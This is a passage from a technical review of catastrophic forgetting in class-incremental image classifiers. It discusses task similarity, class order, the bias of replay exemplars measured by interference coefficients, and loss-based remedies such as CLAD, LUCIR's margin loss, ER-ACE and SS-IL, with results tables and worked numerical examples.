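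*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb et al., 2024) also found that the effect of similarity depends on the size of the model. It analysed two linear regression tasks, the second of which applies a random rotation to the inputs of the first. When the model had far more parameters than it needed to fit the data, intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting. When it had barely enough, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose.

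Other analyses differ even on whether task similarity increases or reduces forgetting. According to Cao and colleagues, Doan and colleagues (2021) used an approximation for very wide networks and found that forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned. Lin and colleagues (2023) found that in linear models with many spare parameters, forgetting need not increase as the best solutions for two tasks move further apart. None of these models describes a classifier that adds competing classes to a shared output layer.

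### Class order and final accuracy

More recently, Lai and colleagues tested all 90 orders of six classes in three tasks. For most training methods, final accuracy was higher when successive tasks were more similar. They suggest that when successive tasks have little in common, the network's weights have to change more, which increases the risk of forgetting.

Their measure of similarity uses only class names. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, turns each name into a vector, and the score for an order adds up the cosine similarities between the classes of each task and those of the next. Lai and colleagues use this score in an evaluation method called EDGE, which replaces the usual three random orders with three others:

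- **A hard order:** similar classes go into the same task, and each task is followed by one that resembles it as little as possible.
- **An easy order:** similar classes go into different tasks, and each task is followed by one that resembles it as much as possible.
- **A random order:** this represents a typical case.

The table compares the lowest and highest final accuracies on six CIFAR-100 classes.

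| Training method | All 90 orders | Three random orders | Three EDGE orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.5–39.0% | 26.2–27.5% | 12.5–28.2% |
| DER | 16.8–45.5% | 24.2–34.2% | 26.4–41.3% |
| iCaRL | 36.3–53.3% | 43.0–43.0% | 38.5–43.3% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 72.5–91.2% | 79.7–90.7% | 73.0–90.8% |
| RanPAC | 98.5–98.8% | 98.7–98.8% | 98.7–98.8% |

The gap of up to 20 points mentioned earlier comes from HiDe-Prompt, but the gap varies greatly between methods. The order hardly matters for RanPAC, which compares features from a pre-trained network with the average features of each class. CODA-Prompt also uses a pre-trained network, but its accuracy on a different image collection ranged from 18.7% to 57.8% depending on the order.

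EDGE often came close to the worst order, and for elastic weight consolidation it found one exactly as bad. This is indirect evidence that the similarity of class names is related to how difficult an order is. But with DER, which enlarges the network for each task, all three EDGE orders scored at least 9 points above the true minimum, and one of the random orders came closer.

Lai and colleagues also offer a proof that task orders in which neighbouring tasks are more similar have lower error. The proof starts from the formula that Lin and colleagues derived for linear regression, which is very different from a deep classifier. Its last step keeps only the similarities between neighbouring tasks and treats everything else as independent of the order. But similarities between tasks further apart also depend on the order, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

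### When a similar task repeats the old one

Cao and colleagues also conclude that less similar tasks cause more forgetting. They study a model that passes through each task's data once, without replay. Their theory assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. If w_i* is the set of weights with the lowest loss on task i, the gap between two tasks is:

gap between tasks i and j = ‖w_i* − w_j*‖²

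Forgetting of task i is how much the squared distance between the model's current weights and w_i* has grown since the model learned that task. Cao and colleagues derive an upper bound on average forgetting in which each gap is multiplied by a coefficient of zero or more. A larger gap can therefore raise the bound but never lower it.

The weight depends on when the later of the two tasks arrives. If the loss curves upwards strongly enough and each task has enough data, the weight is (q + 2)q^(T − j), where T is the number of tasks, j is the position of the later task, and q is a number below 1 that shrinks as the amount of data grows. If q = 0.5, each further task halves the weight of the gaps between earlier tasks, so a gap has a weight of 2.5 if it involves the last task and 1.25 if its later task is second to last.

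This is consistent with the theory that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. An upper bound can rise steadily while the actual forgetting beneath it rises and then falls, and Cao and colleagues say that their bounds cannot capture such effects.

Their measure also judges similarity by how close the tasks' best weights are, rather than by shared features. Photographs of men and women have similar features, but if one task trains the "man" score to be high on men and the next trains it to be low on women, the best weights for the two tasks may be far apart, which would make the tasks dissimilar by this measure. The theory could therefore agree with the class-level evidence, even though the two seem to contradict each other.

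Cao and colleagues trained a small network on six tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each and varied how many classes the last task shared with the first. When the last task repeated all ten, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.4 points after the network had learned them, compared with 26.5 points when no classes were shared.

In this experiment, a similar task trains the network on the same classes again, which amounts to replay. If the first of the five old tasks accounted for the whole difference, its accuracy would be about 21 points higher. The result shows that retraining on old classes helps the network retain them. It doesn't show whether learning "woman" causes less forgetting of "man" than learning "bus" does.

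### A study that found no clear effect

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) found that task similarity alone had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Graham's program learned to cross a maze-like network of paths, then trained on a version with some connections moved. Graham measured forgetting as the change in the number of steps the program needed to cross the original maze, and ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity.

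The results varied enormously, with some changes of several thousand steps, and few pairs of mazes were very similar or very different. A real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Graham also measured forgetting by the absolute value of the change, so an improvement counted as forgetting.

More importantly, the program stored a separate value for each action in each place instead of using a neural network, so updating one value did not change the others. Interference through overlapping features, which is central to the other studies, could not occur. The result therefore has little bearing on image classifiers.

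### Comparing classes or comparing tasks

Class-level and task-level studies may seem to conflict because they measure different things. A class-level study ranks the old classes within one network by how much each is forgotten, while a task-level study usually compares average forgetting in two networks that learned different second tasks. A new task could therefore cause little forgetting on average, with most of it in the old classes that resemble the new task.

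The ImageNet results give this some support. After training on new animals, old animal classes were forgotten more than old artifact classes. However, the old animal classes were forgotten even more after training on new artifacts. The differences are small, and the artifact classes do not show the same reversal. The distinction clearly matters when comparing studies, but there is little direct evidence of how much of the conflict it explains.

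For a developer, the class-level comparison is usually more useful. Before adding the class "woman", a developer needs to know which old classes to protect, and an average over the whole task doesn't show that.

### Output layers and conflicting labels

Separate output layers should make similar tasks less harmful, because the model never has to choose between "man" and "woman" for the same photograph. Ramasesh and colleagues extend their frozen-feature model to this case by adding a trainable layer between the features and the outputs. In the extended model, the change in an old logit is also proportional to the dot product of the two tasks' output weights. If those weights are at right angles, even heavily overlapping features cause no forgetting in this model.

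The type of output layer cannot explain everything, because Lai and colleagues found a benefit from similar neighbouring tasks even when the tasks shared an output layer. Theory gives good reason to think that separate outputs reduce the harm from similar classes, but none of these studies varied both task similarity and the type of output layer, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

Agreement between labels is a stronger explanation. In the small calculation, similar inputs do the most damage when their targets conflict, but can be harmless when their targets match. The experiments fit this well. Cao and colleagues found less forgetting when the new task repeated old classes under their old labels. In the experiment with broad categories, possums and raccoons belonged to "medium mammals" rather than "large carnivores", and forgetting was worst for large carnivores.

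Labels might explain the two-class result with ships and trucks, though this is a conjecture. The paper does not make clear whether the second task reused the first task's outputs. If it did, planes would have used the output for ships, and cars the output for trucks. Because cars look like trucks, the old and new labels would partly have agreed, which would not have happened with cats and horses.

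Researchers could test directly whether conflicting labels are the main cause of forgetting by using two copies of a network that has learned "man" and "dog". Both copies would train on the same new photographs of women, labelled "woman" for the first copy and "man" for the second. If they are the main cause, accuracy on the original photographs of men should fall much more in the first copy. The test would have to check all the old classes, since the second copy is learning a broader category.

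### Final accuracy and difficult tasks

Lai and colleagues measured final accuracy, which can be lower even when a model forgets less, as in the earlier comparison of two training methods. If an order puts "apple" and "pear" in the same task, accuracy on "apple" may start low because the two are hard to tell apart, and it can end lower than in another order even if "apple" loses a smaller share of its initial accuracy. A link between similarity and final accuracy therefore does not establish a link between similarity and forgetting.

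Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, find a comparable result in a simplified language model that reads several tasks in one prompt, without any change to its weights. Similarity can help the model learn a task but harm its retention. Earlier tasks that resemble the current one reduce the error on it, while similar later tasks interfere more with what the model inferred before.

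Lai and colleagues build all their task orders from the same six classes, so making neighbouring tasks less similar means putting similar classes in the same task. A hard order therefore has both dissimilar neighbouring tasks and more difficult individual tasks, and either could lower final accuracy.

The difficulty of a single task could explain much of the gap in accuracy. A network that forgets everything except its two newest classes would score about 33% over the six classes if those two were easy to separate, because it would get nearly all of their images right. It would score about 17% if it could not tell them apart at all. These scores differ by 16 points, even though the network has completely forgotten the earlier classes in both cases. The gap for elastic weight consolidation, which does not use replay, was 26.5 points.

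This explanation is plausible but untested, and there is a reason to expect the opposite. As with "man" and "woman" earlier, the network has full training data for the boundary between two similar classes only if they share a task. The advantage of sharing a task may be lost during later tasks if the network doesn't use replay, but it could be important if the network does.

The 90 orders already contain the data for a better test. There are 15 ways to divide six classes into three pairs, and each division has six possible orders. Comparing only orders within the same division would keep the difficulty of each task's classes constant while changing which tasks are neighbours. If final accuracy still rose with the similarity of neighbouring tasks, the effect could not come from putting similar classes in the same task. Recording each class's accuracy when the network first learned it would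 also show whether the orders with higher final accuracy cause less forgetting.

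## Why equal replay protects classes unequally

With 20 exemplars of every old class, replay gives "man" and "bus" the same share of each training batch. The protection is still unequal because 20 photographs represent the other 480 much better in some classes than in others. Training on representative exemplars changes the network in much the same way as training on the full data would, but unrepresentative exemplars may produce an update that is too weak or points in the wrong direction. Tamajo and colleagues measured this error in the update for every old class during training, and it predicted which classes would lose the most accuracy much better than the mean logit did.

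### What 20 images leave out

The gradient on a class's full data is an average over all its images. A random sample of exemplars gives the right gradient on average, but any particular sample will be somewhat off. If σ is the typical distance between one image's gradient and the class average, the typical error with k exemplars out of n images is:

typical error ≈ σ × √(1/k − 1/n)

With 20 of 500 images stored, the error is about 0.22σ, and with 200 it is about 0.05σ. Storing more exemplars of every class shrinks the errors but does not make them equal across classes. If the gradients of individual photographs vary three times as much for houses as for oranges, the error for houses stays three times as large. This fits the earlier finding that more replay narrows the gap between classes without closing it.

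The formula holds only at the start of a step, before the network has trained repeatedly on the exemplars. Tamajo and colleagues used batches of 64 new images and 64 exemplars. Suppose a second step adds ten CIFAR-100 classes and the memory holds 40 exemplars of each of the ten old ones. Over 170 passes through the new data, the network trains on each exemplar about 2,100 times. It can learn to classify a class's 40 exemplars almost perfectly even if it no longer recognises many other images of that class.

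As in the earlier example with classes A and B, exemplars that the network already classifies confidently have little effect, because an image u of class c changes that class's weights in proportion to 1 − p_c(u). Suppose that, after "woman" is added, the network gives "man" a probability of 95% on 400 of the original photographs of men and 30% on the 100 that look most like women. The average of 1 − p_c(u) is then 0.18. If the network gives "man" a probability of 99% on the exemplars, their average is 0.01. Training on all 500 photographs would then correct the weights for "man" roughly 18 times as strongly as training on the exemplars, and most of that correction would come from the 100 photographs that look most like women.

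### Overfitted exemplars and shrinking margins

Researchers knew that networks memorise their exemplars long before anyone studied differences between classes. They disagreed about whether this memorisation was harmful, since replay with a tiny memory still worked much better than plain fine-tuning. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) tested this in *Rehearsal revealed* by training networks with a shared output layer on five tasks each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MiniImageNet. On MiniImageNet, the memory held 100 images per task, or about 20 per class.

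One study compared a network's weights just after the first task with its weights after later tasks. On MiniImageNet, the later network had zero loss on the exemplars stored from the first task but a much higher loss on that task's test images. Its loss on the first task's full training set had also risen, so it was doing worse on the training images that had not been stored. On all three datasets, the gradient on the first task's test images grew as the network learned more tasks, while the gradient on the exemplars stayed small.

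Verwimp and colleagues explain this by the path the weights take. At first the loss is high on the new images and almost zero on the exemplars, so the weights move towards a solution for the new task alone. They change direction only when the loss on the exemplars starts to rise, and they settle at the edge of the region where that loss is low. The low-loss region for the full old data ends sooner, so the network stops at a point where the loss is low on the exemplars but high on many other old images.

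To test the explanation, they finished each task with up to 20 extra updates on the exemplars alone, which should move the weights back from the edge. With 100 exemplars in total, average accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on MiniImageNet. The gain on CIFAR-10, from 46.7% to 47.4%, was smaller than the variation between runs. With 1,000 exemplars, no gain exceeded 1.6 points. Further training on the exemplars helped, so memorising them is not harmful in itself. But these accuracies are averaged over all classes and do not show whether the most vulnerable classes gained.

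*Multi-layer Rehearsal Feature Augmentation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) links the same overfitting to margins. An image's all-layer margin is how much the activations throughout the network would have to change before the network misclassified it. Larger margins on the training data give a lower guaranteed maximum for the test error. According to Tamajo and colleagues, the study found that the margins of old classes shrink considerably as the network learns new ones, and that the exemplars cannot keep them stable. Tamajo and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, in which the features and gradients of exemplars collapsed into a few dominant directions and carried much less information than those of the full data.

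The problem also affects methods that store no images, only the average features of each old class, and generate artificial features around that average. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) argues that these samples cluster too closely around the average and rarely reach the boundaries with other classes, so they mostly reinforce cases that are already easy. These methods can generate as many samples as they need, so where the samples lie evidently matters more than how many there are. Herding, which picks the exemplars closest to the class average, did about as well as random selection in the studies that Tamajo and colleagues cite, although it might be expected to have the same problem.

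### Splitting the replay gradient

Tamajo and colleagues start from the assumption that the best guide to how well a network preserves an old class is its loss on all of that class's original training images. Let g_c be the gradient of this loss for class c, and r_c the gradient on the class's exemplars. Replay follows r_c when it should follow g_c, and the difference is the bias:

r_c = g_c + b_c

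Not every bias does harm. To measure how much any vector v in an update works against class c, they project it onto the class's full-data gradient and reverse the sign:

interference of v with c = −(v · g_c) / ‖g_c‖

The value is the negative cosine of the angle between the two gradients, multiplied by the length of v. It is positive when v opposes the update that would help class c, and negative when v supports it. The length matters because a very short vector does little damage even if it points in a bad direction.

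An invented example with two weights shows the effect. All three old classes have the same full-data gradient, (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so they are easy to compare. The last column gives the estimated drop in the loss on a class's full data after one update on the exemplars alone, with a learning rate of 0.01. An update on the full data would lower that loss by 0.25.

| Old class | Exemplar gradient | Bias | Length of bias | Interference | Fall in loss |
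|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud | (4.8, 3.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.30 |
| bus | (1, 7) | (−3, 4) | 5.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| man | (1, 1) | (−3, −2) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.07 |

The bias for "bus" is the largest, but it is at right angles to the class's full-data gradient, so it does no harm in this estimate. The bias for "man" is smaller, but it points almost directly against the full-data gradient and cancels most of the benefit of replay. If the network had completely memorised its exemplars of men, their gradient would be (0, 0), the interference would be 5, and replay would not help the class.

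### A limit on the damage from one update

An update combines the exemplars of every old class with the new data. Tamajo and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much it can be expected to raise the loss on class c:

expected change in loss ≤ −η α p_c ‖g_c‖² + η ‖g_c‖ I_c + ½ η² L_c E‖u‖²

Here η is the learning rate, α the weight of replay in the training objective, and p_c the share of the exemplars that belong to class c. With α at one half and ten old classes, α p_c is 0.05. The limit has three terms:

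- −η α p_c ‖g_c‖² is the improvement that class c would get from its share of the batch if that share came from its full data.
- η ‖g_c‖ I_c is the damage from interference, where I_c is the total interference with class c.
- ½ η² L_c E‖u‖² allows for the curvature of the loss. L_c limits how fast the gradient of class c can change, and E‖u‖² is the expected squared length of the whole update's gradient u. The earlier linear estimate has no such term.

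The total interference has four parts.

| Part of I_c | Source of the interference |
|---|---|
| α p_c × interference of b_c | The bias of the class's own exemplars |
| α × sum over other old classes y of p_y × interference of b_y | The biases of the other old classes' exemplars |
| (1 − α) × interference of g_new | The gradient on the new classes |
| α × sum over other old classes y of p_y × interference of g_y | The full-data gradients of the other old classes |

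Adding the class's own bias to the first term of the limit gives −η α p_c (r_c · g_c), the help that the exemplars actually provide. Splitting this quantity into two terms separates the help that replay should give a class from the shortfall caused by its exemplars.

Tamajo and colleagues want to explain how exemplars and new data create differences between classes, so they ignore the parts of the upper limit that depend on neither. This removes the last row of the table, because old classes would compete with each other even if the network could replay all their images. It also removes the first and last terms of the limit, although these may differ between classes too. An upper limit cannot prove that one class will lose more than another, because the actual changes may be well below it. The derivation suggests which quantities to measure, but only experiments can show whether they matter.

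### Three coefficients for a whole step

A step consists of thousands of updates, so Tamajo and colleagues add up each remaining kind of interference over time. Calculating gradients for the whole network would take too much computation, and they use only the output layer. They also calculate the gradients only at the start and after each pass through the data, which gives 171 checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and 101 on Tiny-ImageNet. For each old class c, the coefficients are:

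self-induced = α p_c × Σ_t (interference of b_c at checkpoint t)

cross-class = α × Σ_{y≠c} p_y × Σ_t (interference of b_y at checkpoint t)

new-class = (1 − α) × Σ_t (interference of g_new at checkpoint t)

The self-induced coefficient is high for "man" if the stored exemplars of men poorly represent the full set of photographs of men. The cross-class coefficient is high if the exemplars of other old classes poorly represent their own full sets in a way that lowers the score for "man". For instance, if most of the stored photographs of boys show teenagers, replaying them may lower the score for "man" more than replaying all the photographs of boys would.

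The new-class coefficient uses only the weights that produce the old class's own logit. For each new image, it multiplies p_c(x) by the overlap between the image's features and a weighted average of the old class's features, then adds up the results. These two factors, confusion and overlap, also determined the damage to classes A and B in the earlier example.

In the example with two weights, suppose the gradient on photographs of women is (−2, −1). Its interference with "man" is 2.2. New images make up half of the objective, so they contribute 1.1 at this checkpoint. The three old classes split the other half equally, so the exemplars of men make up only a sixth of the objective and contribute 0.6.

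The coefficients roughly summarize the theory, because they omit the learning rate and the length of the full-data gradient, which both appear in the limit. As a result, a checkpoint near the end of the step, when the learning rate is almost zero and the weights hardly move, counts as much as one near the beginning.

### How well the coefficients predict forgetting

Tamajo and colleagues calculated the coefficients for the same 1,200 steps in which they measured the imbalance. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between each coefficient and class-level forgetting at the end of the step. For the last column, they fitted a linear formula combining all three coefficients to other steps of the same kind, then tested it on the step they left out.

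| Dataset and step | Self-induced | Cross-class | New-class | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, second step | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, third step | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, second step | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, third step | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Excluding the steps that add half of the classes at once raises the second-step correlations slightly. The correlation for the self-induced coefficient becomes 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet, and the correlation for all three coefficients together becomes 0.91 and 0.77.

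These figures are close to the best any predictor could reach, given the noise in the test accuracies. The formula's average error in predicting a class's forgetting score was about 0.06 on CIFAR-100 and 0.09 to 0.10 on Tiny-ImageNet. Chance variation in the test images alone would produce average errors of about 0.06 and 0.08. Tamajo and colleagues attribute the lower correlations on Tiny-ImageNet to noisier and more complex training, but test noise also explains part of the difference.

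The self-induced coefficient's correlation weakens least when the other two coefficients are held constant. On CIFAR-100, it falls only to between 0.73 and 0.78, while that of the new-class coefficient falls to between 0.22 and 0.30. The self-induced coefficient therefore already captures most of what the new-class coefficient can predict.

The relative weights of the two coefficients depend on the size of the memory. When half of CIFAR-100 arrived in the second step, the standardised weight of the self-induced coefficient in the formula fell from 0.78 with 40 exemplars per class to 0.39 with 200, while that of the new-class coefficient rose from 0.13 to 0.49. This would be expected if a larger memory makes the exemplars more representative, so that old classes differ mainly in how much direct competition they face from the new ones.

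Cross-class interference matters more on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, for reasons that Tamajo and colleagues could not identify. In third steps on Tiny-ImageNet with 40 exemplars per class and 20 new classes, it had a slightly larger weight than self-induced interference, 0.59 against 0.55. The difference between the datasets remained in second steps where both had 20 old classes, with a correlation of 0.38 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.22 on CIFAR-100, so the number of old classes cannot be the whole explanation.

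Tamajo and colleagues chose the definition of the new-class coefficient partly from these results, which may slightly inflate its reported correlations. When they used all the weights of the output layer, the correlation at the second step on CIFAR-100 was 0.50 instead of 0.74, so they kept the narrower version. The broader version may do worse because it includes the rise in the new classes' own logits, which lowers the lead of many old classes at once and so does little to rank them.

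### Prediction or early measurement

The strongest coefficient may predict forgetting so well partly because it measures forgetting while it happens. Substituting r_c − g_c for the bias gives:

interference of b_c with c = ‖g_c‖ − (r_c · g_c) / ‖g_c‖

Once the network has memorised the exemplars, r_c is close to zero and only ‖g_c‖ remains. This is the length of the gradient on the class's full data, and it is large when the network misclassifies many of the class's original images. A high self-induced coefficient would then mean that the network has done badly on the class throughout the step, including at the last checkpoint, so it would probably do badly on the class's test images too.

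The timing of the measurements partly answers this objection. Tamajo and colleagues recalculated the coefficients from progressively longer stretches of training and found that roughly the first quarter of the checkpoints (about 43 of 170 passes through the data on CIFAR-100) predicted the final ranking almost as well as the full set. The classes that will degrade most can therefore be identified long before the step is over.

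But measuring the bias early does not show that it is the cause. The plain loss on each class's original images, measured after a quarter of the step, might predict the final ranking equally well. If it did, the coefficient would still describe the problem correctly, since exemplars are unrepresentative when the loss is high on the full data but almost zero on the exemplars. However, the plain loss would detect the problem with less computation.

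### Changing only the new classes

The self-induced coefficient contains no direct contribution from new images, yet it tends to be high for the same old classes as the new-class coefficient. At the second step, the correlation between the two is 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.57 on Tiny-ImageNet, and it is somewhat lower at the third. Tamajo and colleagues suspected that new classes change the network so that the exemplars of some old classes represent those classes less well.

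To test this, they chose 24 steps, one for each combination of dataset, step number, memory size and number of new classes. They excluded steps that add half of the classes, because no other classes remain to replace them. They trained each chosen step 19 times with different new classes, keeping the starting network, the exemplars and the random seed the same. For each old class, they checked whether the runs with more new-class interference also had more self-induced interference.

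They usually did, with a correlation across runs, averaged over the old classes of a step, of 0.51 to 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.40 to 0.64 on Tiny-ImageNet. Because the exemplars were identical in every run, differences in their quality cannot explain the result. How well a set of exemplars represents its class depends partly on what the network learns next.

The running example suggests how this could happen. Until a new class interferes with "man", the network classifies nearly all 500 original photographs correctly, so the gradients on the exemplars and on the full data are both close to zero, and so is the bias. Learning "woman" then shifts the network's predictions for many photographs of men towards the new class. Replay corrects the predictions for the 20 exemplars and for photographs that resemble them, but not for the others. The same 20 exemplars would have been enough if the new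 class had been "train". New classes may therefore cause part of the forgetting by making the exemplars of similar old classes less representative.

This account would also explain why the new-class coefficient loses most of its predictive power once the self-induced coefficient is held constant. At the second step on CIFAR-100, the new-class coefficient's correlation with forgetting drops from 0.74 to 0.35. If new classes harm old ones largely through the bias, holding the bias constant should remove most of that correlation.

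The re-runs show that the choice of new classes affects the bias, but they don't show how. Training on new classes also changes the earlier layers, which could raise both coefficients without one causing the other. A more direct test would keep the new classes fixed and replace only the exemplars of "man" with a set whose gradient is closer to that of the full data. If accuracy on "man" then fell less, that would show that the bias helps cause forgetting.

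Tamajo and colleagues also conclude that some sets of exemplars react more strongly to new classes than others, based on the spread between classes (standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.31). But with only 19 runs, the correlation for a single class has a standard error of about 0.2, so chance may account for much of that spread.

### From the laboratory to a deployed classifier

Several features of the experiments limit how far the results apply. The derivation covers every weight in the network, but the coefficients cover only the output layer, so they reflect changes in the features only indirectly. The sequences had at most three steps, while a product may add classes dozens of times. Tamajo and colleagues used only plain replay. Methods that correct the output layer or train the network to reproduce its earlier outputs change the gradients, so the relative importance of the three kinds of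 interference may differ under those methods.

A larger memory could make the exemplars more representative, but it has drawbacks beyond storage. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (2026) analysed a series of regression tasks with normally distributed data. More replay made the model worse at adapting to new tasks and could reduce the error on old ones only up to a limit. The theory does not cover classes that compete in a shared output layer, so it can't be used to find that limit for an image classifier.

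The coefficients are hard to use in practice, mainly because two of them require the full training data of the old classes, and the new-class coefficient also requires it for calculating the direction of g_c. A deployed replay system often no longer has this data, and a developer who still has it could train on more of it instead. The coefficients are therefore most useful for research.

A developer can look for the same problem with a small set of old images that the network never trains on. About a quarter of the way through the step, the developer compares each class's average loss on its exemplars with its average loss on these held-out images. Suppose the exemplar loss is 0.02 for both "man" and "bus", but the held-out loss is 1.6 for "man" and 0.2 for "bus". The exemplars of buses still represent their class fairly well, but those of men no longer do. The ranking of the classes is more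 informative at this point than the losses, which may still fall before the step ends. If the developer uses the result to adjust the training, the held-out images have to be separate from the final test set.

This check comes too late to help choose better exemplars for the current step, because the developer has to fill the memory at the end of the previous step, usually without knowing which classes will come next. Tamajo and colleagues see this as the main difficulty in giving more exemplars to the classes with the highest self-induced interference.

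## Changing the training loss to protect vulnerable classes

When a developer learns that "woman" is the next class, the memory already holds its 20 photographs of men, but the developer can still change how the network trains on them and on the new images. Some remedies add a penalty to the loss, some remove or reweight part of it, and others correct the logits after training. They target different parts of the damage to "man", and most can make "woman" harder to learn. Very few studies checked whether the worst-affected classes improved.

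### Pushing similar classes apart

Xu and colleagues based their remedy, CLAD, on the correlation between similarity and forgetting. It is meant to reduce the overlap between the features of new classes and those of similar old classes. Before each step, CLAD lists, for each new class, the 10% of old classes with the highest mean logits. With 50 old classes, the list for the new class "woman" contains five classes.

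CLAD then adds two penalties to the loss of an existing replay method. For a new image x, they are:

online penalty = average of 1 + cos(h(x), h(u)), over exemplars u of the listed classes in the current batch

offline penalty = average of 1 + cos(h(x), h_old(u)), over all exemplars u of the listed classes in memory

Here h gives the features in the current network and h_old those in the network saved before the step. (The paper's formulas appear to swap the two sets of exemplars, so the version here follows the text instead.) Each term is 2 if the features point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The online penalty tracks the old classes as their features move, while the offline one keeps the new class away from where the old classes' features were before the step. Each penalty raised accuracy on its own, and using both raised it most.

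Moving a new class away from one old class can bring it closer to another. In the earlier two-class example, the new class had features (0.90, 0.44), and its first update cut class A's lead by 1.51 and class B's by 0.44. If a penalty had first moved those features to (0.50, 0.87), the update would have cut A's lead by only 0.64, but B's by 1.16. A real network has hundreds of features, which leaves more room to avoid this, but B would be on the list of penalised classes only if it was already similar to the new class.

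Xu and colleagues added CLAD to three replay methods: LUCIR, PODNet and CwD. PODNet also keeps features in the middle layers close to their old values, and CwD spreads the features more evenly in the first step. The table shows the gain from CLAD in average incremental accuracy, in percentage points, with 20 exemplars per class. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and classes per step | LUCIR | PODNet | CwD |
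|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 | 1.72 | 0.39 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 | 1.29 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 | 2.65 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| ImageNet-100, 2 | 1.38 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet, 100 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet, 50 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 1.19 |

All 24 gains are positive, although each dataset had only one shuffle of the classes. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on PODNet to its middle layers. CLAD separates features only in the final layer, but PODNet's own training on new images can strengthen the conflict in the middle layers.

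The gains are larger when the memory is smaller. These are the results for LUCIR on CIFAR-100:

| Exemplars per class | Steps of 10: LUCIR | Steps of 10: with CLAD | Steps of 5: LUCIR | Steps of 5: with CLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.65% | 58.22% | 52.46% | 56.09% |
| 10 | 63.28% | 65.49% | 56.80% | 59.33% |
| 20 | 66.16% | 67.57% | 60.43% | 62.15% |
| 30 | 67.62% | 68.57% | 62.96% | 63.87% |
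| 40 | 68.58% | 69.07% | 63.51% | 64.32% |

With five exemplars per class and five classes per step, CLAD adds 3.63 points. Storing five more exemplars per class instead adds 4.34 points, or 7.63 with ten classes per step. With 20 exemplars per class and ten classes per step, CLAD helps about as much as storing ten more exemplars per class. A developer who has the storage should probably add exemplars before trying CLAD.

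Applying the penalties to the least similar old classes, or to randomly chosen ones, lowered accuracy below that of plain LUCIR at every proportion tested. Xu and colleagues explain that the penalties restrict where the network can place a new class, which brings no benefit if there was no conflict. The restriction therefore harms new classes, but the study doesn't measure this harm separately.

The CLAD paper also doesn't report which old classes gained. Tamajo and colleagues call the improvements marginal and object that an average cannot show whether CLAD makes forgetting more even. The harm from random selection is indirect evidence that CLAD acts on real conflicts. A table of accuracy by class, with and without CLAD, would show which classes gained and whether forgetting became more even.

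### A margin for each exemplar

LUCIR already contains a forerunner of CLAD. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, added a penalty that requires each exemplar to match its own class better than any new class by some margin m. For an exemplar u of old class c, the penalty is:

margin loss = Σ_k max(0, m − cos(w_c, h(u)) + cos(w_k, h(u)))

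The sum covers only the few new classes that score highest on that exemplar. Suppose m is 0.5 and a photograph of a man has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the weight vector of "man", 0.5 to that of "woman" and 0.1 to that of "pear". The term for "woman" is 0.3 and the term for "pear" is zero, so only "woman" adds to the loss, and training separates it from "man".

This penalty acts directly on the old class's lead and needs no list of similar classes. Xu and colleagues object that choosing rivals image by image can give inconsistent results for different exemplars of one class, so CLAD chooses them by class. A more basic limit is that the margin applies only to stored images. Once all 20 photographs of men clear it, the penalty is zero, even if the network mistakes many of the other 480 for women. Xu and colleagues first observed imbalanced forgetting in a network trained with LUCIR, so the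 margin loss had not prevented it.

### Shielding old classes from new images

In ordinary training, every photograph of a woman lowers the logit of "man" in proportion to the probability that the network gives "man". Two methods remove this push by leaving the old classes out of the softmax. For an image x with label y, let the loss over a set of classes C be:

loss(x, C) = −ln [exp(z_y) / Σ_{c in C} exp(z_c)]

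The methods differ in which classes they include:

| Method | Classes in the softmax for new images | Classes in the softmax for exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | All | All |
| ER-ACE | New classes in the batch | All |
| SS-IL | New classes | Old classes |

*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ER-ACE, and *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) introduces SS-IL. The next table shows how each method affects the gradient in an invented example. A photograph of a woman has logits of 2 for "man", 1 for "boy", 1 for "woman", 0 for "girl" and −1 for "pear". An exemplar of a man has logits of 3, 1, 2, 0 and −2 for the same classes. A positive gradient means that training lowers the logit.

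| Class | Woman, ordinary | Woman, ER-ACE or SS-IL | Man, ordinary or ER-ACE | Man, SS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | +0.52 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| boy | +0.19 | 0 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| woman | −0.81 | −0.33 | +0.24 | 0 |
| girl | +0.07 | +0.24 | +0.03 | 0 |
| pear | +0.03 | +0.09 | 0.00 | 0 |

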